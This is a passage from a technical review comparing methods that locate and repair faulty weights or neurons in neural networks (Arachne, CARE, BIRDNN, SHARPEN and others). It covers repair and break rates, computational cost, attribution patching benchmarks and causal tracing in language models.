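The most direct test is to keep the search for new values the same and change only which weights it may alter. Sohn and colleagues did this with the 2022 version of Arachne. For each of three image classifiers, they took a random tenth of the misclassified test images as negatives (277 for CIFAR-10, 107 for Fashion-MNIST and 125 for German traffic signs). They ran the repair on the weights Arachne selected (about 12, 8 and 14 in the three networks), on the same number chosen by gradient alone, and on the same number chosen at random. They did this 30 times, with a new sample of errors each time.

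| Dataset | Weights chosen by | Repair rate | Break rate | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient alone | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random choice | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient alone | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random choice | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
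| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient alone | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random choice | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

On CIFAR-10, Arachne's selection corrected fewer errors than gradients alone but spoilt only about half as many correct answers. The network started with about 2,750 errors and 7,250 correct answers. Counting errors outside the sample too, Arachne's selection corrected roughly 200 errors and spoilt about 225 correct answers, while gradients corrected about 320 and spoilt about 430.

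Some of this difference may only reflect how much each repair changed the network, because a smaller change usually corrects fewer errors and spoils fewer correct answers, whichever weights it uses. For each error corrected, Arachne's selection spoilt about 1.1 correct answers and the gradient-based selection about 1.3, a much smaller gap than the one in net change. A fairer test would adjust the importance of the negatives in the search until both selections corrected the same number of errors, then compare how many correct answers each spoilt.

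Sohn and colleagues varied how much negatives counted relative to positives, but only with Arachne's own selection. They repaired the most common error on Fashion-MNIST, shirts mistaken for T-shirts. When negatives counted ten times as much as positives, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on shirts and fell by 24 on T-shirts. When the two counted equally, both accuracies changed by less than 1 point.

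The choice of weights mattered less on Fashion-MNIST than on traffic signs. On Fashion-MNIST, changing the weights Arachne selected corrected about 9 of the 107 sampled errors, compared with about 10 for weights selected by gradient and about 6 for weights selected at random. On traffic signs, Arachne's selection had the highest repair rate, and changing random weights corrected almost no errors.

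Random weights did better than Arachne's on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST when judged only by net change, because changing them left the networks almost as they were. The search's scoring also did little to discourage a net loss, since it counted each error to be fixed ten times as much as each correct classification to be preserved. Localisation therefore gave the search more influence over the chosen errors but didn't reliably make the network more accurate. The break rates would probably be higher on new images, because the search had access to all the test images, including the correctly classified ones it was supposed to preserve.

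The success of a repair also depends on how the selected weights are changed. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to retrain only the weights that Arachne had selected. This almost never changed the number of targeted errors, whereas Arachne's search corrected more than half of them. The researchers suspect that gradient descent works poorly here because the loss changes unevenly as the weights change.

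### When any layer will do

Liang and colleagues tested how much location matters by limiting their activation-based method, BIRDNN, to neurons from a single layer. They repaired one ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network this way, repeating the repair for each of six layers. In five layers, the repair removed every violation of the safety rule in the test samples. In the remaining layer, the fourth, it removed 99.96% of them. None of the six repairs spoilt any positive samples.

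As noted earlier, success in every layer says little about where the fault was.

One likely reason is that the search could change many weights. Liang and colleagues found that changing five neurons was enough in every layer, while changing one or three failed in some layers, especially the fourth and the last. Five neurons with 50 inputs each have 250 incoming weights, roughly 20 to 30 times as many as Arachne changes. The output layer has five neurons, one for each manoeuvre, so changing five changes the whole layer.

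The choice of neurons within a layer may still matter. Liang and colleagues continued to rank neurons by BIRDNN's responsibility score and did not try random ones. In the CARE experiments on ACAS Xu networks, a search limited to random neurons removed only 24% of the violations, but the researchers had tuned that search to suit CARE.

### Sixteen methods on the same five networks

Anyone with a faulty network also has to decide whether to select weights at all or to retrain everything. You and colleagues compared 16 methods of three kinds:

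- **Whole-model methods** (six) retrain or adjust the entire network. HUDD, for example, groups the failing images by what happens inside the network, then retrains it on similar images. Apricot trains about 20 copies of the network on different parts of the data. For each error, it moves the original's weights towards the copies that get it right and away from those that get it wrong.
- **Layer-level methods** (two) use verification or constraint solving to repair a particular part of the network.
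- **Neuron-level methods** (eight) select suspicious neurons or weights. They are Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, GenMuNN, VeRe, INNER and DISTRREP, which gives priority to the most dangerous errors.

You et al. found 36 methods but excluded 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt and one that was too old. They did the study partly because earlier papers had often used test images during the repair, which makes results look better than they are. They therefore kept the repair images separate from the final test images, used a third set to choose the best version of each repaired network, and ran each method three times on each dataset.

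| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before repair | Repair rate needed to offset a 1% break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet5 | 97.90% | 46.6% |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 90.33% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | VGG16 | 86.22% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10S (objects, some without colour) | ResNet18 | 65.54% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | DenseNet121 | 71.70% | 2.5% |

The last column is 1% × p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the accuracy before repair. The more accurate the network already is, the less damage a repair can do before it lowers overall accuracy.

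The whole-model methods corrected about twice as many errors as the neuron-level ones and were the only group to raise accuracy on average.

| Kind of method | Cases | Mean repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Mean negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 25 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 32 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 6 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

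Each case is one method applied to one dataset. Only 11 of the 63 cases corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of these were among the 25 whole-model cases, and one was among the other 38.

The paper's printed formula for the repair rate divides the number of corrected errors by the number of all test inputs, but the reported rates must be shares of the misclassified inputs. The MNIST network misclassified only 2.1% of the images, so no method could score above 2.1% under that formula, yet Apricot scored over 70%.

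The averages are not quite comparable, because many methods did not run on every dataset and the layer-level figures come from only six cases. You and colleagues also excluded any run that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. This happened five times, always with a whole-model method (Editable Training on three datasets, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet). If we count these runs as failures, 10 of 30 whole-model attempts succeeded, still a much higher share than for the other methods. But no neuron-level method lowered accuracy by that much.

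INNER's result on MNIST shows that a high repair rate can still leave a network worse. INNER corrected 23 of the network's roughly 105 errors on 5,000 test images, a repair rate of 21.9%, but it also made about 88 correct answers wrong.

### Larger networks

Arachne's repair rate was 12.7% on MNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10, 4.3% on CIFAR-10S and 0.34% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it corrected about 24 of roughly 7,100 errors and made about 28 correct answers wrong.

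Arachne's way of selecting weights may contribute to this decline, because the number it selects barely grows with the size of the network. If its two scores were unrelated, Arachne would select only about five more weights in a network with a hundred times as many. Changing a dozen or so weights can do little to fix a large network whose errors are spread over 1,000 classes.

But the decline also occurs in some methods that don't select weights. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on MNIST to 2.6% on CIFAR-10S, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. On ImageNet, You and colleagues found that HUDD and two methods that fine-tune the network on altered images corrected relatively more errors without reducing accuracy.

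### Side effects

On average, the neuron-level methods corrected half as large a share of the errors as the whole-model methods did, and turned only slightly fewer correct answers into wrong ones (1.72% of test inputs, against 1.94%), even though changing only a few neurons is supposed to leave everything else alone.

Neuron-level methods differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. I-REPAIR spoilt 4.05% of previously correct predictions, Arachne 0.48% and VeRe 0.06%. But VeRe also corrected only 0.53% of the errors on CIFAR-10, the one dataset where it ran.

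Some users may accept fewer corrections if the repair also breaks fewer correct answers. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, write that companies needing high reliability must keep newly broken answers to a minimum when they update a network. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors are used to a diagnostic system. If an update introduces unfamiliar mistakes, the doctors may rely on their past experience with the system and miss them.

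A repair can also change how the network handles slightly altered inputs and how equally it treats different groups. Arachne was among the three worst methods at resisting small alterations on three of the five datasets. After INNER's repair, small alterations could make the network misclassify 99.7% of the MNIST test images, compared with about 81% before. But INNER improved the fairness measure by 34% on UTKFace, and no neuron-level method made the network less fair on CIFAR-10S.

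You et al. also found ways to reduce such side effects after the repair, including averaging the predictions of the original and repaired networks. Averaging requires running both networks, but it doesn't require knowing which weights caused an error.

### Why changing the whole network worked better

You et al. attribute the advantage of whole-model methods to the way neurons work together. They argue that retraining preserves this coordination because it adjusts all the weights at once, whereas changing individual neurons can disrupt it and fit the repair too closely to a few local features. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

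How much a method changes the weights also seems to matter. I-REPAIR, which trains its selected weights by backpropagation, corrected 19.6% of the errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.9% for NeuRecover's more conservative search, but it also spoilt more correct answers. The same trade-off appears among whole-model methods. Apricot made large changes to the weights and spoilt 2.25% of answers on average, while DeepRepair only fine-tuned the network and spoilt 0.48%. But the amount of change does not explain why whole-model methods usually lost less accuracy for each error they corrected.

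Part of the reason may be that the methods use different data. HUDD and several other whole-model methods learn from the extra images set aside for repair, while You and colleagues list Arachne, CARE and INNER among the methods that need only the training data. If they ran Arachne on training images, they gave it a harder task than its developers did, because at the end of training any small weight change that helps the negatives does equal total harm to the positives. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because Apricot also needs only the training data.

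The study compares complete methods that differ in how they choose weights, how they search and what objective they use, and it did not test any neuron-level method on randomly chosen neurons as a control. It is therefore strong evidence against using current neuron-level methods to improve general accuracy, but only indirect evidence about whether knowing where a fault is helps to repair it.

### Aiming at one kind of error

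Some neuron-level methods were not designed to improve general accuracy. Sohn et al. present Arachne as a quick fix for one urgent kind of error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and expect it to complement retraining. You et al. tested whether the methods could correct ordinary wrong predictions of all kinds, and deliberately left out backdoors and unfairness, which CARE was designed to repair.

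Arachne works better on a single kind of error than on a mix. Sohn and colleagues targeted the CIFAR-10 network's most common error, mistaking cats for dogs, and tested the repair on images the search had not used. It corrected 71% of these errors, compared with 10.8% when they sampled errors of all kinds. As described earlier, much of this improvement came at the expense of accuracy on dogs. The repairs also carried over fairly well to new images. Across the 30 most common kinds of error in each network, excluding the few that Arachne could not repair at all, the repair rate on new images averaged 71% to 83% of the rate on images the search had used.

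They then compared Arachne with Apricot on 15 repairs, covering the three most common kinds of error in each of five networks. On new images, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors on average and Apricot corrected 10.2%. Arachne lowered overall accuracy in 13 of the 15 repairs, by up to 2.4 percentage points, and the average loss across all 15 was 0.8 points. Apricot raised accuracy on one network, lowered it slightly on two and left the other two unchanged.

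The comparison is probably biased in Arachne's favour. To save time, Sohn and colleagues cut Apricot's additional training from 20 epochs to 5 and ran it only once for each kind of error. They also did not try fine-tuning a whole network with the targeted errors counted ten times as much as the positives, which would have shown whether limiting the repair to a few weights helped. NeuRecover provides some evidence that it can help, since it spoilt fewer correct answers than retraining did when aimed at one kind of error.

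Other methods show a similar contrast between narrow and ordinary errors. VeRe's developers reported that it repaired all 36 of their safety tasks, but it corrected almost none of the ordinary errors on CIFAR-10. INNER lowered accuracy on MNIST, but it was the strongest competitor to SHARPEN in tests of backdoor removal by SHARPEN's developers, Sun, Chen and colleagues.

The best evidence that localisation helps repair also comes from narrow faults. In the SHARPEN test described earlier, changing the top-ranked neurons removed almost all of a backdoor's effect, while changing random ones removed almost none. This kind of repair depends on the errors having a common cause, which a mixed set of ordinary errors may lack.

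A repair that targets only a small part of a network can still damage it. Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested AI-Lancet, which traces a backdoor to suspicious neurons and reverses the signs of their values. On one network, it removed the backdoor about as well as SHARPEN did but lowered accuracy by 72%.

### Predicting which answers will change

Which answers a repair corrects or spoils also depends on how sure the network was of them. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, used Arachne to repair three common kinds of error in each of three image classifiers. They then tried to predict the outcome for each image from four numbers that the original network provides:

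- the probability it gave to the correct class
- the gap between its two highest probabilities
- the loss
- the entropy, which is higher when the network spreads its probability more evenly over the classes

Simple prediction models trained on these numbers identified spoilt answers with an average AUC of 0.931 and corrected errors with an average AUC of 0.768. Arachne rarely corrected errors that the network had made confidently, and it was more likely to spoil correct answers that the network had been unsure about.

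Suppose a repair to the toy network raises the score s of several images by 2. Among images that should score above 0, one at −1 moves to 1 and becomes correct, while one at −6 moves only to −4 and stays wrong. Among images that should score below 0, one at −1 becomes wrong and one at −6 stays correct. These results are the same whichever weight the repair changed to raise the scores by 2.

The four numbers contain no information about the weights Arachne changed. Which answers a repair spoils therefore depends in large part on how close each answer was to changing before the repair, although the choice of weights may still affect how many are spoiled.

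Despite the high AUC, a developer may not be able to reliably pick out the answers that a repair will break. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the correct answers were ones the repair had broken. Their best model found 92% of these and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. If a repair breaks only 1% of correct answers, about 6% of the answers this model flags would actually break.

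Some errors may resist repair because their labels are doubtful. Sohn and colleagues also repaired a network that classifies tweets about airlines as positive, negative or neutral. The people who labelled the tweets were usually confident about the ones Arachne corrected and less confident about the ones it didn't. In some of the uncorrected cases, the network's answer may have been as reasonable as the label, so there may be no faulty weight to find.

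Such predictions can help developers decide whether to try a repair. *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four repair methods and ten datasets. Its models selected a method that met the developer's needs in 16 of 24 cases and saved an average of 16% of the time a naive approach would have taken.

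## How much computation does precise location cost?

Most of the computation in fault localisation comes from running the network, so we can compare methods by counting passes. A forward pass runs one sample through the network to get its output. A backward pass works back from the output to compute the gradients, and takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

### Counting the passes

Suppose a network has n neurons and we have m samples, counting negatives and positives together.

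- Recording activations takes m forward passes, because each pass produces every neuron's activation.
- Gradients take m forward and m backward passes, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron and every weight.
- Single interventions take about n × m × v forward passes, where v is the number of values tried for each neuron.
- Exact Shapley values take about 2ⁿ × m forward passes, because they depend on the network's output for every possible set of neurons switched to their faulty values.

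Sun and colleagues' intervention-based method, CARE, took 120 seconds to score 139 neurons on 12,400 samples in their census example. If it ran every sample once for each neuron, it made 1.72 million passes, or about 14,400 per second. The table estimates how long other methods would take at that speed.

| Method | Passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 12,400 forward | 0.9 seconds |
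| Gradients | 12,400 forward, 12,400 backward | 2.6 seconds |
| Interventions, one value each | 1.72 million forward | 120 seconds |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 172 million forward | 3.3 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | 8.6 × 10⁴⁵ forward | 2 × 10³⁴ years |

The fourth row is for switching the neurons one at a time in 100 random orders instead of every possible order. Deep SHAP, the approximation used in SHARPEN, replaces this switching with a single backward sweep, which takes about as much computation as calculating gradients.

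Interventions can be somewhat faster than the formula gives. Changing a neuron doesn't affect the layers before it, so only the later layers need to run again. Intervening on weights would take much longer, because networks have far more weights than neurons. Each ACAS Xu aircraft network has about 300 hidden neurons but 13,350 weights and biases.

### CARE and BIRDNN on the same networks

Liang and colleagues timed CARE against BIRDNN, their activation-based method, on one laptop. They repaired three ACAS Xu networks, and both methods used particle swarm optimisation to search for new weights.

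| Network | CARE, location | CARE, total | BIRDNN, location | BIRDNN, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | 36.0 s | 201 s | 0.07 s | 16.8 s |
| N₁,₉ | 41.3 s | 370 s | 0.07 s | 16.7 s |
| N₂,₉ | 36.2 s | 198 s | 0.08 s | 16.0 s |

BIRDNN located its neurons 450 to 580 times as fast as CARE. The formulas predict a ratio of about 300 if both methods use the same samples and CARE tries one value per neuron, so the measured gap is roughly as expected.

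BIRDNN, the faster method, was no worse at repair than CARE. It removed every violation in the test samples, while CARE removed at least 99.35%, and neither introduced errors on the positive samples. But we can't tell from these results which method located the fault more precisely, because BIRDNN's repairs worked in almost any layer.

The search for new weights took 82% to 89% of CARE's total time and over 99% of BIRDNN's. Even if CARE had located the neurons instantly, its repairs would have taken 161 to 329 seconds.

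Liang and colleagues take BIRDNN's shorter search as a sign that it had found more suitable neurons, but the difference could also have other causes. BIRDNN adjusted 10 neurons, whereas CARE normally adjusts 10% of them, which would be about 30 here. CARE's published procedure also rechecks the safety rule in every round of the search. Search times also vary a lot between experiments. For N₂,₉, CARE's search took 161 seconds in this test but 470 seconds when Sun and colleagues ran it on their own computer. CARE took almost the same time to locate the neurons in both experiments, at 36 and 33 seconds.

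Locating the fault was not always faster than retraining the whole network. Liang and colleagues also have a retraining method, which gives each negative sample a new target based on the outputs of similar positive samples. It repaired N₃,₃ in 1.3 seconds, less than a tenth of the time BIRDNN's location and search took. On the two harder networks, retraining was slower, taking 175 and 87 seconds.

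### When location takes longer than the search

The search needs p × r × m passes if it tries p candidate settings in each of r rounds. With the same samples in both stages, interventions therefore take longer than the search once n × v exceeds p × r. CARE uses 20 candidates and at most 100 rounds, so with one value per neuron, location is the slower stage when there are more than 2,000 neurons. That threshold is lower if the search uses fewer than 100 rounds.

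Location can take a large share of the total time even in small networks, because the search for a repair often stops early. In Sun and colleagues' six fairness repairs, on networks with 139 to 146 neurons, location took 38% to 80% of the total time.

Sun, Chen and colleagues timed the two stages separately when they compared SHARPEN with other methods for removing backdoors. VGG13 classified small CIFAR-10 images, and VGG16 images with 49 times as many pixels.

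| Method | VGG13, location | VGG13, repair | VGG16, location | VGG16, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | 8 s | 24 s | 12 s | 169 s |
| I-REPAIR | 4 s | 8 s | 1,196 s | 305 s |
| INNER | 226 s | 146 s | 389 s | 229 s |
| CARE | 43 s | 466 s | 34,324 s | 5,543 s |

Location took 8% of CARE's time on VGG13. On VGG16 it took 86%, or nine and a half hours, and the repair failed. SHARPEN's repair largely succeeded after 12 seconds of location, so more computation did not lead to a more useful selection here. However, SHARPEN could also compare the attacked network with the version from before the attack.

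### Total times for ordinary errors

You et al. measured the total time for each of the 16 methods they compared. The table lists the times for five that select neurons or weights.

| Method | What it uses to select | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INNER | A probe | 35 s | 13 min | 2 h 9 min |
| GenMuNN | Activation counts | 4 h 26 min | 38 h 50 min | 2 h 25 min |
| Arachne | Gradients and forward impact | 1 min | 19 min | 7 h 41 min |
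| CARE | Interventions | 4 min | 20 min | 65 h 6 min |
| I-REPAIR | Gradients | 17 min | 36 min | 144 h 30 min |

These totals include the repair, so they can't be used to rank the ways of locating a fault. On ImageNet, one gradient-based method was much faster than CARE and the other took more than twice as long. GenMuNN uses activation counts, the kind of score that takes the least computation, but it was the slowest of the five on MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because its genetic algorithm has to test many altered copies of the network.

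You et al. suggest that INNER is fast because it trains the selected neurons instead of searching for new values. But I-REPAIR also trains its selected weights, and it was the slowest method on ImageNet. Running time also seems to depend heavily on settings and implementation. I-REPAIR took 36 minutes to repair ordinary errors on CIFAR-10 in this study, but 12 seconds to repair a backdoor in a test by Sun, Chen et al., who used a slightly smaller network.

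Selecting neurons to change also did not reliably take less time than changing the whole network. HUDD, which retrains everything, took 12 hours on ImageNet, less than a fifth of CARE's time.

### Scoring fewer neurons on fewer samples

Testing whole layers first, and then neurons only in the most suspicious layers, can reduce the number of interventions. In a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, testing every neuron takes 10,000 interventions per sample. Testing the 10 layers and then every neuron in the two most suspicious layers takes 2,010.

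Screening layers first can miss a fault concentrated in a few neurons, depending on how we score the layers. SHARPEN averages the differences over all the units in a layer. If one unit in a layer of 10,000 has a difference of 100 and the rest have none, the layer's score is 0.01. A layer where every unit has a difference of 0.05 scores five times as high, although none of its units stands out. SHARPEN also needs every unit's contribution to compute the layer scores, so its screening mainly shortens the later search, not the scoring.

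Another option is to score only the layers near the output. In networks with convolutional layers, CARE's developers applied it only to the dense layers, which come last. Their traffic-sign network has 107,595 neurons, 774 times as many as the census network, yet locating neurons took only 80 seconds. In a study by You and colleagues, methods that repair one layer or a small part of a network were likewise usually the fastest. One of them, 3M-DNN, took less than a minute on each of the four smaller datasets, though it ran out of memory on ImageNet.

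The risk is that the fault is in an earlier layer. A late layer can still be a good place for a repair, as in NNrepair's two-layer example, but not if the samples the network gets right and the ones it gets wrong look the same by the time they reach that layer.

Using fewer samples reduces the computation every method needs, but makes the scores noisier. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. If a neuron's effect varies between samples with a standard deviation of 1, the error is about 0.1 with 100 samples and 0.01 with 10,000. So 100 samples are enough to separate neurons whose scores differ by 0.5, but too few if the scores differ by 0.05.

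We can therefore use a few samples to rule out most neurons, then test only the remaining candidates on more samples. With 10,000 neurons, testing each on 100 samples takes 1 million passes, and testing the best 50 on 10,000 samples takes another 500,000. Testing all the neurons on 10,000 samples would take 100 million. This works less well for rare errors, because a neuron that causes only 1% of the failures may have no visible effect in the first 100 samples.

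### Estimating many interventions from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching without carrying out each patch. For a component with activation a on one input and a′ on a contrasting input, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the approximation

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) × gradient of the output measure with respect to a

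This calculation, which singled out B in the toy network, needs two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. *AtP\** (2024) points out that these three passes are enough to score every component on a pair of inputs, whereas exact patching has to test each component separately, and the largest models may have billions. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the computation needed for exact patching grows with the number of samples times the number of components, while for attribution patching it grows only with the number of samples.

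In the CARE experiments, Sun and colleagues ranked neurons by the gradient alone and got poor results. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by how much each neuron changed, so we can't infer from those results how well it would do.

Attribution patching is exact only if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′. When the output measure in the toy network is the logistic loss, attribution patching overestimates the effect of restoring B's activation on a negative sample, predicting a fall in loss of 1.46 instead of 1.00. The gradient similarly overestimated the effect of the change to A's weight.

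*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of this kind of error comes from the quadratic term, which describes how the slope changes. One extra calculation, a Hessian-vector product, gives this term for one component. For B, the term is 0.39, which brings the predicted fall to 1.07. Calculating it separately for every component would make the amount of computation grow with n again.

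This correction doesn't help when the gradient is 0 and stays at 0 nearby. Attribution patching therefore misses the effect of neuron E, which switches off neuron F on negative samples. If we start from a positive sample instead, where E is 1, the method predicts that raising E to 5 would lower the score by 8, twice the true amount.

Integrated gradients can handle this case, and *SAGE* (2024) describes them as a remedy for zero gradients. The method averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. With ten evenly spaced points between 5 and 1, F is off at five, where the gradient is 0, and on at the other five, where it is −2, so the average is −1. Multiplying this by the change in E, −4, gives the correct effect of 4. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses ten steps, which takes roughly ten times as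 much computation as a single gradient.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a further problem in transformers, called "attention self-repair". A transformer's attention to different words always adds up to 1, so reducing its attention to one word increases its attention to others. If another word carries the same information, the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to 0, even though the information matters. Patching one attention score at a time would miss this for the same reason that it misses P or Q when either is enough to cause an error. The paper's method, GIM, changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of altering several attention scores together.

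### Estimates against full patching

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares how well attribution patching, full patching and other methods find the parts of a language model that perform a task. Most of the methods score edges, the connections between components such as attention heads.

To test a method, they keep only its highest-scoring edges and replace the values of the others with values from a contrasting input. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They repeat this for ten selection sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. A method's score is the area between this curve and the line for the full model, so 0 is best. They also train one small network to contain a known circuit, so they can check directly whether each method ranks the circuit's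 edges above the rest.

| Method | Names task, GPT-2 small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
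| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Full patching was slightly better on GPT-2 small but much worse in the other three tests. It was too slow to run on the benchmark's larger models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Attribution patching scored between 0.01 and 0.18 on those models, much better than random selection. Integrated gradients usually improved on it, but on one set of difficult science questions the two integrated versions did worse, scoring 0.22 and 0.37 against 0.18 for the plain version.

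Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the surprising result that an approximation beat the measurement it approximates. They had to run full patching on fewer examples because it took so long, and full patching measures the effect of each edge separately, whereas the test removes many edges at once. The second reason also applies to attribution patching, so it can't fully explain the difference. The AUC of 0.28 for the known circuit is especially strange, because noise from a small sample should push the AUC towards 0.5, but 0.28 means that edges outside the circuit usually ranked above those inside it.

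The benchmark therefore supports using attribution patching when compute is limited, but it doesn't show that estimates are more accurate than exact measurements. It also tests how models carry out tasks, not why they make errors. Attribution patching did much worse when it selected whole components instead of edges, scoring 0.28 to 0.69. Mueller and colleagues attribute this largely to how they measure size, since including a component means including all its outgoing edges. A repair method that changes all of a neuron's outgoing weights has a similar disadvantage.

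### Correcting the estimates with a few exact patches

One compromise is to estimate every neuron's effect, then check the most important neurons with exact patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that some of these checks can also improve the estimates for unchecked neurons. Their method, GUIDED-AP, works on one layer at a time.

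1. It estimates the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. It divides the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate, draws a small random sample from each group, and patches those neurons exactly.
3. It takes the median error in this sample and adds it to all the other estimates.
4. It spends the rest of its budget on exact patches for the neurons with the largest estimates.

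The third step helps because many neurons' errors on the same input have the same sign. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If the sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 2.0, the median is −0.2, which is about right for most neurons. The mean is 0.24, which would shift most of the estimates in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 exact patches per layer and compared the results with full patching. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each, GUIDED-AP took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that used the same time to check only the largest estimates. On a model with 32 billion parameters, GUIDED-AP took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer, and its average error was 14% to 18% lower than the other method's.

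Whether GUIDED-AP saves time depends on the task. On the names task, checking the largest estimates took 2,416 exact patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, 32 patches were enough and took 0.4 seconds, so GUIDED-AP was slower. On a task about recalling facts, GUIDED-AP did not reach the target.

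The simpler method may be good enough for fault localisation. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, and a repair that changes only a few neurons needs little more than that. The correction mostly improves the estimates for the thousands of neurons with smaller effects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each component's typical error from earlier inputs and use it to correct the estimates on new ones. For average effects on the fact-recall task, this cut the error by 75% to 79% without any exact patches on the new inputs. But on the names task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models. They suspect selection bias, because they measured the errors mainly on inputs where a component's estimated effect was large, and those errors may not be typical.

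## Do these methods work on large language models?

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers and small control networks. Language models are far larger. Qwen2.5-32B has 1.77 million neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, so intervening on each one separately would take 1.77 million forward passes per sample. Most studies of language models therefore score neurons by activation or gradient, or intervene on whole layers. The models in the studies below have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights.

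Unlike a classifier, which picks one answer from a fixed list, a language model also writes its answer token by token, so an early wrong token affects everything after it. It is often unclear which answers are negative samples, because two programs with no lines in common can both work, and a paragraph can be partly true. Researchers have to decide what counts as wrong before they can score any neuron. Many avoid this problem by using questions with one short answer.

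### Tracing a fact through a model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used such questions to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching applied to hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds for one token after one layer.

1. In the clean run, they give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store every hidden state. The model answers "Seattle".
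2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but reset one hidden state to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. They measure the effect of that state as (probability of "Seattle" with restoration) − (probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run), and repeat this for every token and layer.

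Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve the fact as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

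Causal tracing needs a clean run in which the model gives the right answer, so it locates knowledge rather than errors. If a model always places the Space Needle in Portland, there is no correct run to restore activations from.

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, that changes the outgoing weights W of one feed-forward layer:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the layer's activations for the subject, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen so that the layer's new output leads to the new answer. C records which activations tend to occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including C reduces the edit's effect on other text, so ROME protects existing behaviour when it changes the weights, but not when it chooses the layer.

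### Where tracing points and where edits work

Hase and colleagues found no relationship in GPT-J between where tracing located a fact and where edits worked best, although the two should match if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Edit success depended almost entirely on which layer they edited.

One reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer tested. Hase and colleagues measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the difference between layers probably comes from the poor results at the last one.

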